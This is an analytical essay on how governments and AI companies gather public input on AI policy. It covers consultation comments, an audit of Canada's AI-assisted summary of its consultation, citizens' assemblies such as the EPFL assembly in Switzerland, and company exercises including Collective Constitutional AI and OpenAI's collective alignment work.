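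### Who supplies the evidence

To study what commenters offer officials, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 American calls for comment on AI, choosing only calls that led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested that these seldom contain much substance. Individuals wrote 80 percent of the dropped comments. After removing duplicates and unreadable files, the researchers had 2,664 comments left, less than a fifth of the total. Their results therefore describe organisations and unusually thorough individuals.

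They used a language model to find every source that a comment cited, and compared groups at equal length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length | Sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
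| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities and civil society organisations cite more than twice as many sources in their comments as businesses do. This is not what one would expect if AI companies were using public comments for what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain control over a rule by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match.

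The finding counts against only one version of the theory, though. A citation points to information that other people can usually look up. A developer may cite nothing when it tells an agency that a certain safety test takes six weeks, and an official who cannot check the claim elsewhere depends on the developer even more. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, 709 in all. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any citation changed an official's mind, and they note that companies can reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and congressional testimony.

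Trade associations cite different sources from the companies they represent. Businesses mostly cite websites. Associations cite legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses do and government documents 2.3 times as often, but they cite research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. But the study compared groups as a whole. Their explanation would be better supported if somebody matched companies with their own associations and found that the associations supplied what their members left out.

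Officials also have to watch for organisations that cite themselves. More than half of the 779 commenters examined did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55 percent of all such citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. Officials can therefore tell little about how one-sided a comment's sources are from the fact that it comes from a nonprofit. In addition, 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been through peer review, so officials often have to judge their quality without the help of peer review.

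### What each group writes about

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of American consultations, covers 42.3 million comments on rules of every kind, sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. It uses language models to split the comments into separate claims and label the main concern behind them. The table gives the two most common concerns for each group, leaving out a mixed "other" category.

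| Group | Most common concern | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Economic costs and benefits (63%) | Scientific and technical evidence (15%) |
| Law firms | Legal authority (67%) | Economic costs and benefits (13%) |
| Labour unions | Safety (39%) | Economic costs and benefits (30%) |
| Expert organisations | Public health (29%) | Economic costs and benefits (25%) |
| Advocacy groups | Environment (44%) | Public health (11%) |
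| Individuals | Environment (35%) | Public health (20%) |

The environment ranks high partly because the collection includes agencies that manage land and wildlife, so the percentages would be different for AI. The pattern of specialisation is more likely to carry over, because Spangher and colleagues found clear differences in what each group raised even when the groups were commenting on the same proposal.

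Spangher and colleagues read this as support for information capture, which seems to contradict Tran and colleagues. American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and show that they have legal authority. Industry and law firms concentrate on these points, which officials cannot easily ignore, while individuals spread their comments over many subjects.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A company can cite few sources and still write about the subject that an agency is most obliged to address. But neither study shows that companies control the outcome. A manufacturer knows what a rule would cost it and a union knows which machines injure people, so each may be writing about what it knows. A more direct test would be to find cases where a company and a union want different changes to the same provision, and check whose version the agency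 adopts.

No group in this data raises the full range of concerns, so an official who hears from only one or two groups will miss some. In Bonomi's terms, most commenters are specialists and the official has to be the coordinator.

### How officials sort and summarise the answers

Reading the Action Plan responses at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help with comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

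Whoever sorts the comments has to decide whether to count them equally or weigh them by the evidence they contain. Counting them equally would have made the White House's AI plan mostly about copyright, while weighing them by evidence would have left out thousands of individuals, as Tran and colleagues' analysis did. Officials seem to prefer weighing by evidence. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should also take ordinary people's letters seriously as expressions of democratic preference.

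The weakness of her argument is that people choose whether to write, so the number of letters can't show how common a preference is. An opinion poll measures that better. Short letters can show that a harm exists and how it comes about, and an official can learn this without counting the letters.

Canada is the best-documented case of a government using AI to sort the answers. Its consultation on a national AI strategy ran for 30 days in October 2025 (Digital Journal, *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?*). More than 11,300 people and organisations answered up to 26 questions, and 83 percent were individuals (BetaKit, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). The industry ministry used several language models to classify the answers, and people reviewed the work at various stages. The ministry then drew on the results to draft its public summary. A 28-member task force separately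 submitted 32 reports.

### An audit of Canada's summary

The ministry also released the answers, so outsiders could check the summary against them. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, did this for two topics, education and public trust. The audit covered 5,253 English-language texts from about 2,900 people, most of whom answered on both topics. The ministry's summary of each topic was six sentences long.

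The method relies on embeddings. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mahajan compared each person's answer with each of the six summary sentences and kept the best match:

coverage of person i = the highest similarity between answer i and any summary sentence

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no similarity. The average score was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust.

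For comparison, Mahajan drew six respondents at random, treated their answers as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. These random summaries scored 0.57 and 0.58 on average. The official summaries therefore covered the public's answers 9 percent and 8 percent less well than the answers of six randomly chosen respondents.

Mahajan classes respondents as effectively excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9 percent of respondents on education and 15.3 percent on trust were excluded. The rates varied widely between groups of people who gave similar answers. On trust, the summary excluded 88 percent of the 193 people in a group that distrusted both the technology and those who oversee it. On education, it excluded 79 percent of the people who criticised the use of technology in schools. Nobody was excluded in the group that wrote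 about skills for the digital economy.

The overall figures of 15 to 17 percent are the least informative part of the audit, because they mostly result from how it defines exclusion. People count as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and in any bell-shaped distribution about 16 percent of cases fall that low. If the ministry had written a far better summary that raised everyone's score by 0.2, the threshold would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

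The comparison with random answers avoids this flaw, but some of the gap could come from style, because real answers resemble each other in length and tone while official summaries use official prose. Mahajan's results suggest this, since very short answers scored lower and answers with firm, directive wording scored higher, even after adjustment for other features of the text. As Mahajan acknowledges, the measure also can't distinguish leaving out a point from generalising it fairly. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement, the similarity is only moderate even though the summary includes the point.

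Mahajan found that only 13 to 18 percent of the respondents' key concepts appeared in the six-sentence summaries and takes this as a sign of selective extraction. But summaries that short couldn't include most of the more than 2,200 distinct key phrases for each topic.

The differences between groups are harder to dismiss, because the same groups did badly when Mahajan used two other embedding models or changed the threshold. But critical groups were not always excluded more. Under 1 percent of a group sceptical about AI in education counted as excluded, compared with half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. Yet the trust summary opens with transparency, and one of its six sentences mentions strong scepticism.

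The most convincing evidence comes from individual sentences, because readers can check them. The education summary says that respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training. But the respondents whose answers came closest to this wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training. Supporters of workforce skills and critics of classroom technology also disagreed with each other, but the summary presents only the supporters' side.

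People who counted as excluded on one topic often counted as excluded on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both, 154 were excluded twice, compared with about 54 expected by chance. The way they write may be one reason. Their opinions may be another, since someone who distrusts AI in schools probably distrusts it elsewhere too.

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but the evidence for this is thin. Officials reviewed the models' work and wrote a report that had to be useful to a government planning to adopt AI, so the gaps may have come from them. Tired civil servants working by hand might have done worse. Testing this would require scoring a summary that people wrote from the same answers without AI.

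Officials can make any summary easier to check by linking it to what people wrote. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that does this and tests it on answers to an EU consultation about digital fairness. The system assigned 15,368 topic labels to 4,322 documents and backed them with 20,951 word-for-word quotations. A critic who suspects that a label misrepresents somebody can read the quotation. The system shows what material officials had when they made their decision, but it does not determine how much weight a topic deserves.

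### What reaches the policy

After summarising the answers, a government can explain what it did with them. NTIA's final report in July 2024 barely referred to the comments. When Aaronson asked why, the agency arranged an interview and then cancelled it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said citizens had improved the text, but it did not mark any changes, and the structure and content stayed much the same.

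Australia did more, publishing a response in January 2024 that linked people's concerns to specific actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. The government took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. Published documents are also an imperfect guide to how much submissions influenced policy, because officials can use an idea without crediting it, or credit one they would have adopted anyway.

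Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 percent of people in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. This may discourage some of the others from responding.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in different groups' letters about the AI Action Plan with those in the final plan. Individuals wrote about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development.

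The plan and the companies' letters cover similar topics, but this does not prove that the letters influenced the plan. The president had already ordered a plan that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Companies answered the government's question, while many individuals objected to its premise. The plan could have covered the same topics even if no company had written. Companies may also have persuaded officials earlier, in meetings, and then repeated the same points in their letters.

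A letter and a government plan can cover the same topic and still disagree. For example, a group might write to demand tighter export controls, and the plan might relax them. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the plan included an unusual proposal that only one group had made and that the government had not previously supported.

Binding rules are easier to study because agencies publish a draft first. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the provisions that agencies later changed or added. Among the comments matched to a changed provision, agencies copied wording from 11 percent directly into the final rule and adopted the substance of another 12 percent in different words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. When people checked 70 of these cases by hand, they confirmed about 80 percent of the direct borrowings.

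These numbers show that comments can matter, but they cover only comments that matched a change. Agencies can also reply at length without changing their rules. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, though the earliest studies did not find this.

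### Whether language models open consultations to more people

A citizen who needs three hours to comment on a proposal could now ask a chatbot to explain it and draft a reply in minutes. It could also help her get past the filters that remove short comments without sources. But a fluent draft may differ from what she would have said herself.

Spangher and colleagues tested this on 558 past proposals. They asked several language models how each rule should change and compared the answers with what people had written. The models matched people's style and ways of arguing quite well, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims appeared in any human comment.

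The models were also much milder than people. About 5 percent of the claims by one of them, GPT-5 mini, opposed the proposal, compared with 30 percent of human claims. Arguments from personal experience almost vanished, falling from 5.8 to 0.8 percent, while 60 percent of the model's claims were about procedure. Most of the models agreed most often with commenters from government or industry and least often with labour unions. (Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, so the models are not the only reason.)

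Telling a model to write as a union member changed its position more than the content of its arguments. It argued for the union's side without information about the issues unions had raised. Letting GPT-5 look up facts from comments on other rules helped more. The share of its claims that people had also made rose from 18 to 25 percent. The models apparently lacked information, which users can supply. A nurse, for example, can tell the chatbot what an AI scheduling system did to her ward, which is the kind of experience it leaves out by itself. The results are therefore a stronger argument against comments generated with one click than against using AI to write up one's own case.

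The tested models are also old. Within the study, the gap between the groups that a model agreed with most and least shrank from 30 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to seven for GPT-5. The most advanced models of late 2026 may do better, though that needs testing.

None of this shows who would use the help. Trade associations can use the same tools, and they already know which calls are open and what officials need. An agency could find out by offering an assistant to a randomly chosen half of the visitors to its consultation page. The assistant would ask about a visitor's experience before drafting anything. The agency could then compare the two halves to see who finishes a comment, whether the comments add anything new, and how often officials respond to them.

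AI makes comments easier to write, but officials have no more time to read them. An official with 100 hours to read 300 comments can spend 20 minutes on each. If AI increases the number to 3,000, she has two minutes for each. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, many from mass campaigns, years before chatbots could write a convincing letter. When every comment is well written and three pages long, an official can no longer use length and polish to judge which ones took any thought. She may then rely more on names she recognises, which would favour the organisations she already hears from.

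## Citizens' assemblies and public input run by AI companies

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a citizens' assembly as a group of members of the public, randomly sampled to reflect the wider population, who explore an issue and recommend policies. In a written consultation, by contrast, officials hear only from people who decide to write. AI companies have used parts of the assembly method to ask people how their products should behave.

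### What the lottery, the pay and the briefing are for

Citizens' assemblies invite people who would never have heard of a consultation. Members then learn things from experts and written briefings that they would not learn at work. Organisers often pay members and cover travel and childcare, so that people on low incomes can afford to come. In a group of 40, each member has a real chance of influencing the result.

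The participation formula suggests that people would not join an assembly for the influence alone. In the earlier example, a safety rule was worth $20 to each citizen, and a written comment had a one in ten million chance of changing the outcome. Suppose an assembly member has a 5 percent chance of changing a recommendation, which in turn has a 10 percent chance of changing the government's decision. Her overall chance is 0.5 percent, which is 50,000 times the commenter's, but her expected gain is still only 10 cents for several days of work. If officials always ignore assemblies, her expected gain is zero. Pay and the satisfaction of doing a civic job have to provide the rest of the motivation.

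Lack of interest is the hardest obstacle to remove, because people can throw the letter away.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, ran a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva over two weekends. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

1. Invitation: the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who got a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend all four days.
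2. Stratified selection: the organisers drew 40 volunteers in a weighted lottery. They adjusted each person's chance so that the group would come close to targets for age, sex, education and political position.
3. Briefing: an EPFL professor explained how AI works and what resources it needs, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty.
4. Deliberation: small groups sorted their concerns into eight clusters, which the assembly cut to five.
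5. Recommendations: members drafted proposals, voted on them and corrected the wording together on a large screen.
6. Official reply: a government that commissions an assembly can promise beforehand to answer each recommendation. A university organised this one, so no authority had to answer. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates.

The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

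One proposal asked for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Members had spent four days at EPFL, with an EPFL professor as their main teacher, though they may well have reached this view on their own. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests the staff behaved fairly. The rating is weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, since people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

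### How a low acceptance rate skews the group

Only 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing to come. Suppose that a fifth of those invited were already very interested in AI and were much more likely to volunteer. The rates below are invented, but they give the real total of 177.

| | Invited | Volunteered | Share of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very interested in AI | 1,400 | 105 (7.5%) | 59% |
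| Everyone else | 5,600 | 72 (1.3%) | 41% |

A random draw of 40 from these volunteers would include about 24 very interested people, compared with 8 in a representative group. Balancing the group by age, sex and education would hardly help if interested people are spread evenly across those categories.

Stratified selection corrects for the traits it measures. University graduates made up 44 percent of those who answered the Swiss questionnaire, 49 percent of the volunteers and 38 percent of the final group. People on the political right made up 11, 7 and 8 percent of the same groups. But the members were regular voters with strong civic engagement, which the selection did not target. The organisers could also have balanced the group on familiarity with AI, which was covered in the questionnaire.

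Getting more people to accept invitations is a more general remedy, because it also reduces differences that nobody thought to measure. If 5 percent of the less interested people in the example had volunteered, the very interested would have made up 27 percent of the volunteers instead of 59 percent. The EPFL AI Center blames the low response partly on short deadlines and a technical subject. Longer notice is cheap, but higher pay or a personal visit would cost more, and assemblies are already expensive. France's climate convention of 2019–20 cost over €5 million for 150 members, or more than €33,000 each.

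### What governments have done so far

In May 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, invited all residents to discuss AI through an online programme called Engaged California. In October the state published the themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box", according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy, which is a weak commitment. Because participants chose to join, the results can't show what most Californians want.

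Ireland has used citizens' assemblies more than most countries, but its politicians were still asking for one on AI in mid-2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended one among 85 proposals in December 2025 and again the following June. Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025) gives the December date.

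In Britain, the University of Edinburgh wants a permanent assembly on AI and society, but few people have demanded one. A petition for an urgent assembly with binding recommendations had 85 signatures when it closed in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Most people probably never saw the petition, and those who would benefit from choosing members by lottery are also the least likely to campaign for it.

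### How deliberation changes opinions

The best recent figures come from a forum that Meta held in November 2025 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI glasses, which can film and interpret what the wearer sees. They read briefings that an advisory committee had checked, talked in small video groups and questioned experts with competing views. Software ran the groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting quiet people to talk. Participants answered the same survey before and after, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results.

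| View on AI glasses | Before | After | No opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose glasses that are always on and decide what to record | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.3%, 3.9% |
| Want recording only when the user asks for it | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0%, 1.9% |
| Want workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7%, 1.7% |
| Want no rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3%, 0.4% |
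| Want governments to set the rules for use in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 10.6%, 3.2% |

Deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds. Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two, so on balance most of the increase came from people who had had no opinion or had been in the middle. The last row is the least certain because the average score on that question barely changed.

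People also tend to like AI more after deliberating. Since 2023, Meta and Stanford have asked participants in ten national samples whether AI has a positive effect on their lives. The share who said yes rose after deliberation in all ten, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The Swiss members became more favourable too. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a Stanford research page, summarises an experiment with a control group which found that people supported the use of AI in decision-making more after learning about specific uses.

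A company that sells AI therefore has a commercial reason to hold such forums. The change in opinion could still be genuine, since people may have feared something worse than what they learned about. The same discussions also made Meta's participants more hostile to glasses that record automatically. A useful check would be to have the company's critics write the briefing for a randomly chosen half of the groups and see whether those participants also warm to AI.

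### What companies ask and what they do with the answers

Four exercises show how far companies have gone in using public input. The table records a change in a model only if the organisers measured it and published it with their results.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the answers became | Change in a model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for training a model | Less bias, in a research model | Anthropic |
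| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Proposed edits to OpenAI's rules | None yet, as the edits were still to come | OpenAI |
| Forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 Americans | A report | None | Meta |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | A report | None | Each of six companies |

Anthropic's experiment used public input most directly in training. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles. They trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers in line with those principles, and to prefer answers that fitted them better. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the resulting model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on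 ordinary tasks. This shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the bias test covered only some of the participants' principles, so it doesn't show whether the model followed the others.

OpenAI's participants helped revise the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, but did not read it. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. One of OpenAI's models ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

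The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it could agree with people for reasons unrelated to the written rules.

Researchers and an automated system then looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes for internal review. OpenAI agreed to clarify that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted the models to be allowed to write more content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults (LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025)).

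OpenAI's refusal on political targeting is easy to defend, because someone who ranks a single persuasive message can't see the effect of a campaign sending ten million. But OpenAI could have explained this danger to the participants and asked them again. It also did not show them its final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood what they meant.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers used the same answers to build a tool for scoring models' answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 requests. For example, participants wanted an answer about universal basic income to cite evidence from real trials. The more of these criteria a model's answer meets, the higher it scores. To check the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60 percent of the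 time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, about 75 percent of the time.

So the tool captures a crowd's preferences fairly well but any one person's poorly. A shorter version keeps only two to four compatible criteria for each request and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views. Using this version to shape a model would train out the minority's wishes. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the public feedback methods it was investing in (*Our approach to the Model Spec*).

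The industry-wide forum was more like a real citizens' assembly, because participants heard from experts and talked to each other. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, and outside groups checked the briefing for balance. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, unless the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these findings and calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration, but does not commit Meta to any change.

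### Why companies seldom ask

For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies, interviewed people in the industry about public participation. The researchers spoke to 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them at AI companies. Most approved of public participation, but few could describe an example from their own company. Many had agreed to talk because they already knew the subject, so participation was probably even rarer than their answers suggest.

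They described several obstacles. Participation is expensive, and most AI engineers have no training in it. Nobody is clearly responsible for organising it, and those who do get little recognition. Some worried about exploiting people from disadvantaged groups to make a product look responsible. One recalled the company telling them to "go back and get a different answer". Companies also saw little reason to publish what they learned, partly because rivals could use it.

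The most general systems were the hardest to consult people about. A tester can say whether a translation app is confusing, but it is much less clear what to ask the public about a model with thousands of uses. One interviewee had brought people together to discuss AI models in general, but the company saw no useful result.

Some of this has changed since ChatGPT made the technology familiar. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big tech driven deliberative projects*. Software that moderates discussions has presumably made them cheaper, and the Stanford forums avoided the problem of generality by asking about one product or one kind of use. The drawback is that such narrow questions leave out larger decisions. No company in the four exercises in the table asked whether it should train or release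 a more powerful model. Worried members of the public would probably most like to influence that decision, and a company has most reason to keep it to itself.

### The charge of participation without power

Groves and colleagues concluded that company exercises gave participants no power to decide. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue more broadly that the way public bodies record participation filters out whatever would constrain them. An agency counts meetings and sorts comments into categories that it chose beforehand. These categories cover concerns about data security but not objections to building the system at all. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people and go ahead with the project.

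One study examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county described six meetings with the community, but the people it named were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations. None of the documents shows families taking part. In Detroit, residents spent years opposing police use of facial recognition. The city council heard them but renewed the contract in 2020. A law passed in 2021 requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, but it lets the police define the emergencies in which they can skip these steps.

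Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of an independent privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions:

- the power to refuse was in law before any particular case arose
- the commission was independent of the police
- the city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful
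- the police had to report every year

Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

The three cases the researchers picked can show how this filtering happens, but not how often. The researchers also argue that better record-keeping only makes the filtering more efficient. This makes their theory hard to disprove, since both good and bad records would support it. Still, the theory fits OpenAI's exercise well, because participants could rank four answers but could not use the ranking to object to the product.

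There is also evidence that public input can have an effect. Anthropic adopted one clause from it for a deployed model, and OpenAI promised to change some wording. In Montréal, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to define what makes a public space inclusive, and a researcher used their judgements to adjust an image generator. When residents compared pictures from the adjusted and original models, they preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times (Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*). Public input clearly changed that model, although more than half of the comparisons favoured neither version.

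The organisation could make all these changes without giving up much. Larger changes seem to need outside force. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in a binding referendum the next year. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of the country's climate convention "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The referendum let Irish voters make the decision, while the French government kept control over most of what happened to the convention's proposals. Irish campaigners had also been working on the issue for decades, so the result wasn't due to the assembly alone.

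Researchers could test whether company exercises lend unearned legitimacy. They could tell one randomly chosen group that a company had consulted 1,000 people about its AI, and tell another group the same but add which requests the company had refused. If trust rose in the first group but not in the second, the critics would have a strong case.

### Whether a few hundred people can stand in for everyone

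A few hundred people are enough for a rough estimate of public opinion. With 319 people chosen truly at random, a result of 50 percent is uncertain by about 5 points either way. With 40 people it is uncertain by about 15, so a vote of 24 to 16 is weak evidence of which side most of the country would take. A group that small is more useful for finding arguments and workable proposals than for measuring opinion.

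Informing participants also makes them less typical of the public, as the rise in opposition to always-on glasses showed. The survey before the discussion measures what the public thinks now, while the survey afterward estimates what it would think with time and good information. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, has long argued that the later survey deserves more weight. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone who did not take part would then have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and may disagree with.

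Lafont's objection is strong when an assembly makes the decision and much weaker when it only advises. People who stay out of AI policy already leave it to companies, officials and lobbyists, most of whom have more to gain from the result than a citizen chosen by lot. Assembly members can also publish their reasons for others to judge. In the Irish referendum, voters who had not attended the assembly made the final decision. No comparable vote exists for AI models, so an assembly on them would have to persuade a legislature or a company.

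*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a much bigger role for an assembly, which would represent all of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. The paper compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare of his own, but he will chase the hare if he expects the others to leave. Similarly, companies and countries might all prefer a slower pace if they could trust each other to keep to it. For that they need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators invited in by the companies can't reassure a rival government.

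Independence might make such an assembly credible, but its members could not inspect a data centre and would depend on the same few evaluators for their facts. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 170 from China and 40 from the United States, the two countries whose governments would have to act on the assembly's conclusions. Both governments would have to let their citizens speak freely and then accept the judgement of a group made up mostly of foreigners.
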